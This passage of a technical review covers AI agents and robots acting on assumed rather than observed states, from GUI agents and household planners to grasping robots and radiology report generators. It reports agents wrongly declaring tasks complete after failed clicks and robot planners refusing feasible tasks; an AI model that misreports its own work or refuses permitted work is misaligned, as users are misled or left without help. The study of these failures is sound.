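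The most useful fix was a check before the click that cropped the chosen element from the screenshot, compared it with the goal, and searched the screen for a better match if it didn't fit. This reduced the error rate from 96–100% to 56–75% and required about two extra model calls per action. The check prevents some wrong clicks, but it can't detect whether a click had any effect.

### Failing to recover from a wrong first step

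An agent should have a chance to correct itself if later screenshots are accurate. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* tested this on short web tasks of up to six clicks, falsifying the listing only at the first step and keeping everything afterwards truthful. Without any false listing, three models completed 77 to 86% of the tasks. After following the false listing, models recovered in at most 3% of cases on tasks that needed two or more steps, compared with 41 to 63% on tasks that needed only one.

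The 3% doesn't measure how often agents notice their mistakes. A wrong click can lead to a page with no way back, so an agent might notice the error and still fail. The experimenters explain the result by agents committing to a branch they cannot undo. Ordinary software often has a back button or an undo command, so an agent that notices its mistake may recover more easily there.

An agent's failure to notice that an action failed is also hard to classify. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, divide agents' failures into four groups. They place "assuming a failed action succeeded" under cognitive failure, which covers mistakes about the goal, the next step or the condition for success. They put misreading the visible screen in a separate group.

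Choi and colleagues had a model label the failures of GPT-5.4 mini on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs. The labelling model classed 82.6% of them as cognitive failures. That category includes assuming an action succeeded, but also following the wrong step of a plan, stopping too early and solving a different task, so the agent assumed success in at most 82.6% of the failures. A failure could have several labels, and 73.1% were labelled as misreading the screen.

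In one of the failed runs, the agent had to play a stream in VLC, a media player. It opened the right window but missed the Play button, then concluded that the task was complete. It may have misread the next screen or never examined it. The definitions don't make clear which label such a run should get. Believing that a window is open when it isn't counts as misreading, but an agent may believe this because it assumes that its click worked.

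### Describing the change before judging it

*Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two errors better. It studies agents with three parts: a planner that sets the next goal, an operator that carries it out, and a reflector that compares the screenshots from before and after to judge whether the action worked. Of 223 failed runs with one model, GUI-Owl-32B, the paper traces 61 to a wrong judgement by the reflector. The reflector misidentified what had changed on the screen in 43 of these runs, and in the other 18 it identified the changes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

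Poor observation accounted for about 70% of these errors, so even perfect observation would have left the other 30%. These proportions come from a single model and could well differ for a stronger one.

Ma and colleagues modified the reflector so that it has to describe what changed before it judges whether the action succeeded. An ordinary program first compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel, groups the differences into regions, and draws a numbered red box around each. It also marks where the agent clicked. The model then describes what changed in each box and discards irrelevant changes, such as a clock moving on by a minute. At this stage it receives the action, such as a click at certain coordinates, but not its purpose. It receives the purpose only in the final step, along with the cleaned-up pictures and descriptions, and then makes its judgment.

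This raised the reflector's accuracy by 7.11%. Across four models, the average share of tasks completed rose by 5.94 percentage points on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, and by 4.95 points on a Windows benchmark. All four models improved on both benchmarks. Tasks took about 13 to 16% longer, even though the agents needed fewer steps.

GUI-Owl-32B completed 37.9% of the tasks with the ordinary reflector and 44.8% with the full method. Adding only the red boxes raised the rate to 38.1%, while having the model describe first and judge afterwards, without boxes, raised it to 42.1%. The boxes helped mainly when the model also had to write down what was in them.

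In another test, the model knew the purpose of the action while it described the changes. The share of completed tasks fell by 1.4 points, perhaps because the model described what it expected to find. This drop was small compared with the whole method's gain of seven points. Removing the screenshots from the final step, which left only the written descriptions, did much more harm. The agent completed 34.3% of tasks, fewer than with the ordinary reflector, so the descriptions evidently left out important details.

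The method should also help with clicks that do nothing, which Desktop-Delta Bench omits, because finding no changed region is a clear warning that a click may have had no effect. It can't help when a click succeeds without changing the screen, as when a program saves a file.

### High scores on short tasks, lower scores on long ones

These weaknesses may seem at odds with agents' scores on whole tasks. In the original OSWorld evaluation, the best model completed 12.24% of tasks and people completed 72.36%. Pillai and colleagues note that leading agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026. The table compares the OSWorld scores they collected for six models with the same models' results on Desktop-Delta Bench. The ordering figures cover all 463 items, with and without a decoy, and are for the better of two reasoning settings, with no task instruction given. The last column shows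 the average F1 over the five types of action.

| Model | OSWorld tasks completed | Screenshots ordered exactly right | Average F1 for type of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 64% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3% | 54% | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.2% | 39% | 0.75 |
| Holo 3.1 | 80.4% | 26% | 0.54 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 39% | 0.63 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 28% | 0.56 |

Holo 3.1 is within three points of Gemini 3.6 Flash on OSWorld but 38 points behind it on ordering. An agent can evidently complete most OSWorld tasks without being able to reconstruct what happened on the screen. OSWorld scores only the final state of the computer, so a mistaken belief along the way doesn't affect the score if no later decision depends on it. As long as most clicks work, an agent that assumes they worked will usually be right.

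That assumption does more harm as tasks get longer. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a person about 1.6 hours at the median and an agent about 318 tool calls. The best agent Pillai and colleagues cite completed 20.6% of them and averaged 54.8% with partial credit. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) list a newer result for Claude Opus 5, which completed 31.4% and averaged 68.3% with partial credit.

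A rough calculation shows how few errors this takes. If every call had the same small, independent chance of an error that the agent never repaired, a completion rate of 31.4% over 318 calls would correspond to

1 − 0.314^(1/318) ≈ 0.0036,

or about one such error in 275 calls. The same agent would complete 95% of tasks that needed only 15 calls. Real errors are not independent, and the longer tasks are harder in other ways, so this does not measure how often agents misjudge a click. But it does show that a high score on short tasks is compatible with a rate of unnoticed errors that ruins most long ones.

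Agents can get some of this information from text instead of screenshots. Lu and colleagues had models work through a command line, where each command returned text and screenshots were optional. GPT-5.5 completed 25.7% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks this way, compared with 13.9% in its published result, while GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed, at 27.6% compared with 27.3%. The comparison is approximate because Lu and colleagues left out three tasks.

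An agent with a command line can list a folder or read a file to check whether a save took effect, which may account for some of GPT-5.5's gain. But the agent could also write its own tools and keep notes in files. When Lu and colleagues took the file system away from GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed only 15.5% of the tasks.

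## Household robot planners asked to use objects that are absent

Household robots, like many browser agents, often plan from text. A perception program turns the camera image into a list of objects, and a language model plans from that list and the user's instruction, without the image. If the instruction mentions a dishwasher that isn't on the list, the model has to detect the mismatch, or the robot may put knives into an empty cabinet. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 2,574 prompts in which the task didn't match the scene. Of these, 1,596 were built from the household simulator VirtualHome and 978 from another, BEHAVIOR.

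### From a list of objects to a goal

Each entry in the list gives an object's present state and its possible states. A pair of trousers, for example, might be clean now but could become dirty or folded. The language model translates the instruction into a symbolic goal, a formal description of how the room should be when the robot has finished. A goal can specify an object's state ("the washing machine is on") or a relation between two objects ("the soap is inside the washing machine"). Other programs turn the goal into actions, so if the model invents an object at this stage, the robot may go looking for it.

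Chakraborty and colleagues created the mismatches in four ways, which they illustrate with a laundry task. The robot has to put soap and clothes into the washing machine and switch it on.

To add distractors, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, work up to three absent and irrelevant objects into the instruction. When an instruction to do laundry mentioned a refrigerator, a model included the refrigerator in its goal, although the robot didn't need one. To test removed objects, the researchers deleted items from the list that were necessary for the task. When both the washing machine and the soap were missing, a model left the soap out of its goal but kept the washing machine.

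For the synonym test, the researchers renamed the listed objects, so "washing machine" became "washer" and "soap" became "detergent". The test then counted "washing machine" in a model's goal as an invented object. To make a scene that contradicts the task, they replaced the list with objects from an unrelated room, such as a table and a plate. The robot cannot do laundry there, so the right answer is an empty goal or a refusal, but models often still set a goal for the washing machine.

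### How often the models named absent objects

The main measure is CHAIR, which comes from research on image captions:

CHAIR = number of absent objects named / number of all objects named

A goal that names five objects, two of them absent, has a CHAIR score of 2/5, or 40%. Naming five more objects that are present would lower the score to 20%, although both mistakes would remain. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also drew up lists of absent objects and measured what share of them each model named, a measure they call POPE. The table gives CHAIR scores for six of the models in VirtualHome.

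| Model | Ordinary scene | Distractors | Removed object | Synonyms | Contradictory scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 16.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

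Between ordinary and contradictory scenes, the share of named objects that were not on the list rose from 1.5% to 37.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 0% to 6.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A planner that ignored the list and copied every object from the instruction would score close to 0% in ordinary scenes and close to 100% in contradictory ones, so all of these models took some account of the list. The 37.6% figure understates Llama's errors, because the correct goal in a contradictory scene names no objects. The other 62.4% of the objects Llama named were on the list, but most of them presumably had nothing to do with the task.

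CHAIR can also exaggerate how often a model invents objects. In BEHAVIOR's contradictory scenes, 45% of the objects that Llama named were absent (CHAIR), but it named only 12.8% of the absent objects it could have named (POPE). Llama probably returned many empty goals, which lower POPE but aren't counted in CHAIR. The models invented more in VirtualHome than in BEHAVIOR, and Chakraborty and colleagues think one reason is that VirtualHome's instructions are less detailed. BEHAVIOR's instructions spell out nearly every step, whereas a VirtualHome instruction may just be to write an email, which leaves the model to work out that this takes a computer and a keyboard.

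### Some counted errors are harmless

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored worse with synonyms than in contradictory scenes, but calling a washer a washing machine is surely a smaller mistake than planning to use one that isn't there. A person would understand either word, but robot software may look for an exact name. In one goal, a model put the "bucket" next to the sink and the detergent inside the "pail", which a program could take for two different objects. A lookup table of synonyms would solve most of this. Some of the replacements were also poor synonyms, such as "mess hall" for "dining room" in the worked example given to GPT-4o.

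Some of the distractor errors are also harmless. In a room without a printer, one instruction was to place books on a shelf and "be sure not to bump into the printer". The model set the goal of not touching the printer. This counts as an invented object, but the goal accurately reflects the instruction, and the robot can hardly fail to achieve it. The results for removed objects and contradictory scenes are therefore better evidence of plans that would go wrong.

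### Turning on the shower instead

A model can also produce a bad plan without inventing any objects. In one contradictory scene, the instruction was to turn on the washing machine, and the list contained a bathroom and a shower. The model set the goal of turning on the shower. Its CHAIR score was 0% because the shower exists, but a robot with this goal would run water for no reason. In another case, the instruction was to pick up a cat and stroke it. The model wrote that there was no cat and that it could not fulfil the goal, but then planned to pick up a pair of trousers instead. These examples came from Claude and Gemini models, which invented the fewest objects overall.

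Chakraborty and colleagues took only the answers that named no absent object and counted how many were empty goals or refusals. In VirtualHome's contradictory scenes, the share was 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19% for Llama-3.3-70B. So about four in five of the Llama answers that named no absent object still set a goal for something else in the room.

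When the researchers only removed an object, the share of empty goals and refusals was between 3 and 20%. This result is less serious than it seems, because they treat an empty goal as the only right answer. If only the soap is missing, a sensible robot could load the clothes and report that it found no soap.

### Overlooking the list or overriding it

The main experiment described the room in text, so misreading an image can't explain the errors, as with the text-only browser agents. The models either failed to use the description or followed the instruction despite it. The model in the cat example clearly did the latter, since it stated the problem and then set a goal anyway. Written reasoning from two small DeepSeek models also suggests this. One of them noted that the washing machine "isn't listed, which is a problem", then assumed it was part of the scene. These are selected examples,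 and a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what determined its answer.

It is less clear how much of this comes from learned expectations. In the laundry example, the model wrote a goal that kept the washing machine but dropped the soap. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to name things that usually occur together. But the instruction named both objects, and the model may have kept the washing machine because the task makes no sense without it.

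The models' assumption is sometimes reasonable, because people seldom ask for a washing machine they don't have, and perception programs miss things. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of instructions involve objects the room lacks and that the program misses 10% of the objects that are present. If one requested object is missing from the program's list, the probability that it is really absent is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or 34%, so it makes sense for the robot to look for it. If the instruction needs three objects and the list has none of them, the probability that the room lacks them is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), or 98%, provided the program misses each object independently. This justifies some of the errors with removed objects, but not those in contradictory scenes, where most models did worse.

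### Correction messages and pictures

Chakraborty and colleagues had three small models in VirtualHome try again after either a general message that their answer was inconsistent with the scene or a specific message naming the absent objects. With distractors, the specific message reduced the share of absent objects that the models named from 61–81% to 0–5%. In contradictory scenes, the share fell from 66–71% to 55–61% after the general message and to 25–42% after the specific one, so the models still often planned to use objects they had just been told were absent.

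A program has to compare the goal with the list to write the specific message. The same program could reject any goal that names an absent object, which would be more reliable than asking the model to reconsider, but it would not catch the goal of turning on the shower.

Another remedy changes how the model picks its words. Ogunleye, Abdelrahman and Lourentzou (2026), in *3D-VCD*, run the model on the real input and on a distorted version, and compute a new score for each possible next word:

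new score = (1 + α) × score with the real input − α × score with the distorted input

where α sets the strength of the correction. Words that score highly whatever the scene contains lose ground to words that depend on it. Ogunleye and colleagues report fewer invented objects on HEAL's distractor prompts, but they give no results for contradictory scenes. For these prompts, the method also compares the instruction containing distractors with a clean version of it, which a robot in a real home would not have.

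Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a small test with pictures on three models that accept images. It covered only distractors, because the other changes would have required new simulated rooms to photograph. The models named 32 to 47% of the distractors when they had only the picture, 30 to 41% with only the list, and 24 to 36% with both. The researchers attribute the lower rates with both to the models' ability to check one source against the other. Describing the room twice, in any form, may instead give it more weight against the instruction. Testing the models with the text list repeated would help to separate the two explanations.

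### Newer planners that work from a photograph

The models in HEAL are now out of date, but newer ones still don't reliably decline such requests. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave planners a photograph instead of a list. They took 1,250 images from five robotics datasets and generated 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as they stand. Of these, 1,250 require an object that isn't in the picture, such as a rubber duck, and the rest are ambiguous, contradictory or impossible in other ways. GPT-5.4 Mini judged whether each answer was a plan or declined the task, and its judgments matched people's labels on 97.5% of 200 sampled answers.

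When the object was missing, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 75.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined 59.4%, and GPT-5.4 declined only 10.4%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, declined 31.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the oldest of the four and had already been included in HEAL. In one failure, GPT-5.4 described picking up a red card beside a box when there was no such card.

GPT-5.4 Mini did worse with more reasoning, declining 12.7% of the missing-object instructions with reasoning turned off and 4.6% at the highest setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results in HEAL fit this pattern. Its CHAIR hallucination score in VirtualHome's contradictory scenes was 36.0% with reasoning and 18.4% without. Yeke and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may help a model construct a workaround when it should stop.

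The wording of the prompt made a far larger difference. The standard prompt asked the planner what it would do to complete the task and did not mention declining. The researchers then added a statement that declining is a valid response and listed situations that call for it. On a sample of 1,000 instructions of all kinds, this raised the rate of declining from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. The size of the increase suggests that the models had some ability to tell that something was wrong with the instructions.

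But a planner that refused everything would score 100% on this test, because the robot should decline every instruction in it. Yeke and colleagues do not report how often the new prompt made the planners refuse tasks they could have done. The situations listed in the prompt also closely match the test's categories, so the improvement may be smaller for problems not on the list.

The harm done by needless refusals depends on how often people make impossible requests. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), 50 people wrote questions about videos of indoor scenes. About 32% of the 500 questions that the researchers reviewed lacked the information needed for an answer. People probably make fewer impossible requests in their own homes, where they know what they own. If so, most refusals by an overcautious robot would be mistakes.

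A photograph can't show that an object is absent from the house. In this test, an answer such as "I don't see a mug, so I would first scan the area" counted as declining, while a plan to scan a desk for a missing note and then pick it up counted as a failure. In a real home, both responses might be right.

### Planners that can search the house

In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) let planners look for the objects. They tested three planner designs using GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, on seven long tasks in the Habitat simulator, running each design 450 times. The most successful design, adapted from a method called ReAct, receives new images and feedback after each action before choosing the next. In some runs, the researchers removed objects that the task needed. The planner was supposed to search likely places, report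 what was missing and finish the rest of the task, and the researchers scored it only on what was still possible.

The ReAct planner tried to use an invented object in one run in 450 (0.2%), and the other two designs never did. These figures are not directly comparable with HEAL's because they cover all runs, including those with nothing removed, and leave out attempts to use an object that the robot remembered. Even so, invented objects seem to be a much smaller problem here. The newer model probably explains part of the difference. The step-by-step design may also help, because a planner that has to find an object before using it is likely to discover that it isn't there.

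Missing objects still did damage. Muriki and colleagues score each run as

score = share of requirements met × (person's actions / robot's actions),

where the fraction in brackets cannot exceed 1. A robot that meets 80% of the requirements in 30 actions, when a person needed 20, scores 0.8 × 20/30 = 0.53. With objects removed, the ReAct planner's average fell by 14 percentage points. The person's count comes from a demonstration of the same version of the task, so the fall is not just the price of a necessary search. In some of the failed runs, the robot kept exploring and went back to places it had already searched. It had invented nothing, but it also never concluded that the object wasn't there.

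Simply adding "not found" to a robot's available actions can lead it to give up too soon. *VLN-NF* (2026), a test in which robots have to navigate to objects that may not exist, requires them to explore before they report that the target is missing.

*OntoPlan* (2026) includes more encouraging examples, from a planner that works with a structured description of a building. When the user asked for a skateboard, the planner replied that it had found none in either living room on that floor and asked where else to look. It did less well when the user wanted juice brought from a laundry room to the kitchen. The planner replied that the juice was already in the kitchen, but didn't mention that the building has no laundry room. The test included only ten impossible instructions in one building, too few to show how reliable such replies are.

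These planners can at least tell the user that something is missing. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) found in *ConflictVLA-Bench* that robots that turn camera images directly into movements often keep moving towards the original target when a task is impossible, so a robot that fails such a task has not necessarily declined it.

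## Robots that navigate and grasp by an assumed layout

The planners described so far state their goals, so a program can compare each named object with the scene. A robot can also act on an expectation without stating it. For example, a robot sent to find a refrigerator may head for the kitchen before any refrigerator is in view. This is usually sensible, because the robot will look around once it gets there. A robot arm may close its gripper where a soup can stood during training, although the can is now elsewhere. This is harder to justify, because the arm's camera already shows the can.

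### Using common sense to choose where to look

A robot in an unfamiliar home draws a map as it moves. Roboticists call a border between seen and unseen space a frontier, and the simplest way to explore is to keep going to the nearest one. *ESC* (2023) describes a method that also considers the objects and the room around each frontier. A robot looking for a refrigerator would then choose a frontier next to a stove over a slightly nearer one next to a bed.

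Shah, Equi and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation with Large Language Models*, obtained such a ranking from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. They asked it ten times which group of objects was most likely to lead to the target, and ten times which was least likely to. Each frontier near a group of objects then received the score

score = 300 × share of "most likely" votes − 150 × share of "least likely" votes − distance.

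A frontier with 8 of the 10 "most likely" votes gains 240 points, so the robot will make a long detour to reach it. If the votes don't favour any frontier, the robot goes to the nearest one.

In simulated homes, a robot that always chose the nearest frontier found its target 61.1% of the time, and adding the language model's votes raised this to 68.9%. An earlier system that always went where a language model suggested succeeded 54.4% of the time, which was worse than using no model. The simulator supplied correct object labels, so misread images can't explain the difference. Shah and colleagues also ran a real robot in a cafeteria and an apartment, where the nearest-frontier method ran out of time and using the votes again worked better than always following the model's suggestions.

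A language model can help a robot choose which room to search, but it gives little help with where to look within that room. In *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, Miura (2026) had two models generate furnished rooms and used these to predict where a target would be in real ones. Compared with a search that treated every position as equally likely, the predictions reduced the area to be searched by 1.5 to 7.7% of the room's area. That was only 10 to 32% of the reduction from predictions based on real rooms, or 29 to 58% when Miura smoothed both sets. The generated rooms contained suitable objects for their type, but the models didn't reproduce how closely furniture stands to the walls in different types of room.

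### Deciding where to look and deciding what is there

As an invented example, suppose a home has four rooms, and the target is in the kitchen 80% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other three. A robot that tries the kitchen first visits 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 rooms on average, compared with 2.5 if it searches the rooms in random order. If the kitchen is empty, the robot loses some time and keeps looking. A robot that reports the target is in the kitchen without looking is wrong 20% of the time and has no step that would correct the error.

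Shah and colleagues' system separates these decisions by having the language model rank the frontiers and letting only an object detector end the search. Tang and Chaudhari (2025), in *Active Semantic Perception*, go further and have a language model generate several versions of the unexplored part of the home, including whole rooms. They then send the robot to viewpoints that should reveal which version is right. The robot uses the invented rooms only to choose viewpoints and builds its map from what its cameras see, so a bathroom that doesn't exist can waste a trip but shouldn't end up on the map.

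Wasted trips can still make a search fail. In one trial in *Knowing Where to Look* (2026), a robot had to find a book on a bookshelf that faced the kitchen. The planner, a language model, had it open a snack drawer and a kitchen cabinet and then inspect both tables, and time ran out before it reached the shelf. A bookshelf is the obvious place to look for a book, but the planner tended to investigate objects already on its map instead of exploring, and the shelf presumably wasn't on the map yet. *Language-Enhanced Mobile Manipulation for Efficient Object Search in Indoor Environments* (2025) gives a clearer case of misleading common sense, in which a language model could direct the robot to inspect an outer fridge panel that doesn't open.

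The more serious error occurs when the robot wrongly decides it has found its target. In *Knowing Where to Look*, the detector could label a distant orange textbook as a snack box, and the robot then picked up the wrong object. The obvious precaution would be to move closer before accepting the label.

### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and produces the robot's movements, with no written plan in between. Developers usually start from a vision-language model and train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing tasks correctly. π0.5, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, generates ten short movements at a time. In the experiments below, the robot carried out five of them before the model received new images.

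Most developers test these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to notice. A robot that always went to the same spot could therefore get a high score. They changed the tasks and tested three models that had each scored over 90% on the original ones.

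When researchers moved the objects, success fell to about zero, except that π0.5 still completed 38% of the tasks in one of LIBERO's four suites. The arm went to where the object had stood in the demonstrations. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the arm picked up the soup, and when they removed the bottle altogether, it closed its gripper on air. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx".

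The tests with replaced and removed objects are examples without a success rate, because no correct grasp was possible. They also don't measure how often a robot would hold back. For a better test, Hou and colleagues suggest pairing each impossible task with a possible one that starts from the same state. A robot counts as having declined only if it can do the possible task and doesn't make the usual movements in the impossible one.

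Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found smaller drops in success when they changed the layout. Success fell from 94.2% to 70.4% for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and from 97.1% to 77.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. But some of these changes only added objects to the table, which affected several of the models very little. Moving the target lowered success much more, though it was probably moved a shorter distance than in *LIBERO-PRO*.

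Newer models handle changed layouts better, but still not well. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor from the same group as *LIBERO-PRO*, moved the target before or during the task. π0.5's success rate fell from 93.3% on the unchanged tasks to 61.9%, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.1% to 20.8%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that completes 87.8% of the altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points more than π0.5, but its training method does not by itself solve large rearrangements. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), which tests robots with degraded, delayed or conflicting images and altered scenes, includes 200 trials on a physical arm and about 196,000 in simulation.

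### What the robot has memorised

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models replay memorised movements. A competing explanation is that they follow a language prior, an expectation learned from text. Either would make a robot ignore what is in front of it, but a language prior would send it to where soup is usually found, and a memorised movement to where the soup was in the demonstrations.

Memorisation from the demonstrations is the more plausible explanation. Nothing written on the internet specifies where soup stands on LIBERO's simulated table, and Miura's results suggest that language models are poor at such positions anyway. A language prior also can't easily explain why a robot does the same thing when its instruction is "xxx". Experimenters could settle this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the objects' positions swapped for one copy, and then moving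 the objects. If each copy reached for the position from its own training, the error would come from the demonstrations. If both reached for the same position, the error would come from something they had learned earlier.

It is still unclear what the robot has stored. It could be a movement triggered by a familiar scene, or a location linked to an object's name. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* is more careful about this than its predecessor and states that the behaviours alone do not establish memorisation as the mechanism.

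Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six models to distinguish these possibilities. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which is more informative than whether the task succeeded. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the other, they left the scene as it was in training and asked for a different object in it. A robot that follows the scene should then go to the original target. A robot that has linked names to places should go to where the newly requested object stood in the demonstrations for that object, even though something else is there now.

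| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Completed after the swap | After the swap, closed at the object's old place | New request, closed at the original target's place | New request, closed at the new target's old place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 0.6% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 97.7% | 0.2% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 83.5% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
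| π0 | 94.2% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 16.6% | 60.5% | 18% | 78.5% |

After the swap, five of the models behaved almost identically, but the models differed when given the new instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA ignored it and did what they had always done in that scene. The three π models responded to it, but by going to a remembered place. None of the six reached the requested object in more than 1% of these runs.

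Fei and colleagues' results fit the first pattern. On one suite, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When they changed the target within a scene, the robot tended to fetch the original target.

"Replay" is probably too strong a word, because the models did use their cameras. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the camera images, success fell to almost zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that vision helps with small corrections near the gripper but doesn't redirect the arm to a distant object. This fits their finding that π0.5 always reached the target when the target had moved less than 20 cm, but only 24% of the time when it had moved more than 30 cm.

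Neither of Zhang and colleagues' tests can distinguish a stored movement from a stored destination, but changing the arm's starting position could. A robot that repeats a fixed series of movements should end up off target by about as much as its start was shifted, while one that remembers a destination should still arrive at the old place. When Fei and colleagues changed the starting position, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. This suggests a fixed movement, but they reported success rather than where the gripper went, and the arm may have failed for other reasons.

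### Finding the object and reaching elsewhere

A robot that goes to an object's old location may have failed to find the object, or may have found it and gone there anyway. Zhang and colleagues examined this by measuring attention, which determines how much each token in the network draws on the others. In π0.5, the tokens for the object's name drew on the image patches showing the moved object 6.4 times as strongly as on an average patch. In the four other models they measured, the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.5. So π0.5 seemed to have located the object, although it usually reached elsewhere.

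Attention alone doesn't show that this knowledge affects the movement, so Zhang and colleagues also blocked parts of the network. The instruction can influence the arm through the image, when image tokens draw on the object's name and the movement tokens then draw on the image. It can also do so directly, when the movement tokens draw on the instruction.

In 200 runs with swapped objects, π0.5 normally reached the requested object 29 times. It reached the object 64 times when the direct route was blocked, and never when the route through the image was blocked. These counts exclude cases where the object had moved to a spot that another task had used in training, because a robot might go there out of habit. Blocking the direct route raised the number of completed tasks, which includes those cases, from 15 to 81.

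π0.5 therefore does use what it sees, but a remembered place attached to the words of the instruction usually prevails. On the unchanged tasks, it reached the object in 199 of 200 runs without the direct route. This makes it unlikely that blocking the route simply disturbed the network in some lucky way. It also explains how the habit survives training: as long as the soup never moves, finding it and remembering it lead to the same spot, and the demonstrations don't penalise either.

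The same intervention did not help π0. With the direct route blocked, its gripper still closed at the old place in 198 of 200 runs and never on the moved object. π0 probably fails to connect the name with the right part of the image. Both robots return to the old place, so watching them would not show that they need different remedies.

### Strengthening what the robot sees

Zhang and colleagues turned the blocking experiment into a remedy for π0.5 that needs no further training. The model starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they describe a movement. At each step, the remedy replaces the model's usual adjustment with

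new adjustment = adjustment without the direct route + 5 × contribution of the image route.

The image route's contribution is the model's usual adjustment minus the one it computes when the main camera's image tokens cannot use object names. This removes the pull toward the remembered place and strengthens the pull toward the object in view.

On the suite in the table, success after the swap rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, and the share of runs in which the gripper first closed on the right object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%. Success on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method needs extra computation because the model has to work out each adjustment three times. Zhang and colleagues chose the factor of 5 using some of the same starting positions as in the evaluation, but they report that the gain also holds on runs they had not used to choose it.

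An existing method that amplifies the effect of the whole instruction is not a substitute, because it strengthens both routes at once. It lowered success on the swapped tasks in this suite from 16.6% to 16.4% and on ordinary tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. In the alphabet soup task, the robot reached the right can in 5 of 50 runs, down from 21, and mostly grabbed the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

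The other option, further training, has had mixed results. A training method called RSS reached 54.8% on the same suite. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, extra demonstrations of altered tasks raised π0.5's success by only 6.9 points with moved objects, but by 76.5 points with obstacles in the arm's path.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy works only if the model can find the object. It didn't help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, because π0.5 did not reliably match the name to the right part of the image. The remedy also doesn't check that the object is there. If someone removed the soup, the robot would presumably still reach for something. To prevent this, a separate detector would have to confirm the target before the arm moves, much as Shah and colleagues' robot needs a detection before it ends its search.

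## Radiology reports compared with a fixed "normal" text

A radiology report that wrongly calls the lungs clear reads just like a correct one, whereas anyone watching a robot arm close its gripper on air can tell that something went wrong. Developers train report generators to predict radiologists' reports word by word from the matching scans. Because most of the training reports state normal findings, these models often produce default-normal reports, which state normal findings whatever the scan shows.

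### Why normal sentences are the safe output

During training, each word of the radiologist's report adds to a total that the training process tries to make as small as possible:

loss for one word = −log(probability the model gave to that word)

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Suppose 95% of reports contain the words "no pneumothorax" and 5% describe one. A model that can't detect a pneumothorax minimizes its average loss by giving "no pneumothorax" a probability of 95%. If the software always picks the most probable wording, every report will include "no pneumothorax".

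A model that does detect something may still write the denial. If the pattern in a scan is 10 times as likely with a pneumothorax as without one, the probability of a pneumothorax is

0.05 × 10 / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.34,

so the denial is still the more probable sentence. The pattern would have to be more than 19 times as likely to change that. A radiologist who put the chance at 34% would surely mention it, because missing a pneumothorax can be far worse than raising a false alarm. The loss takes no account of these costs. It also gives every word equal weight, so five words about a tumour count for little beside 100 words of normal findings.

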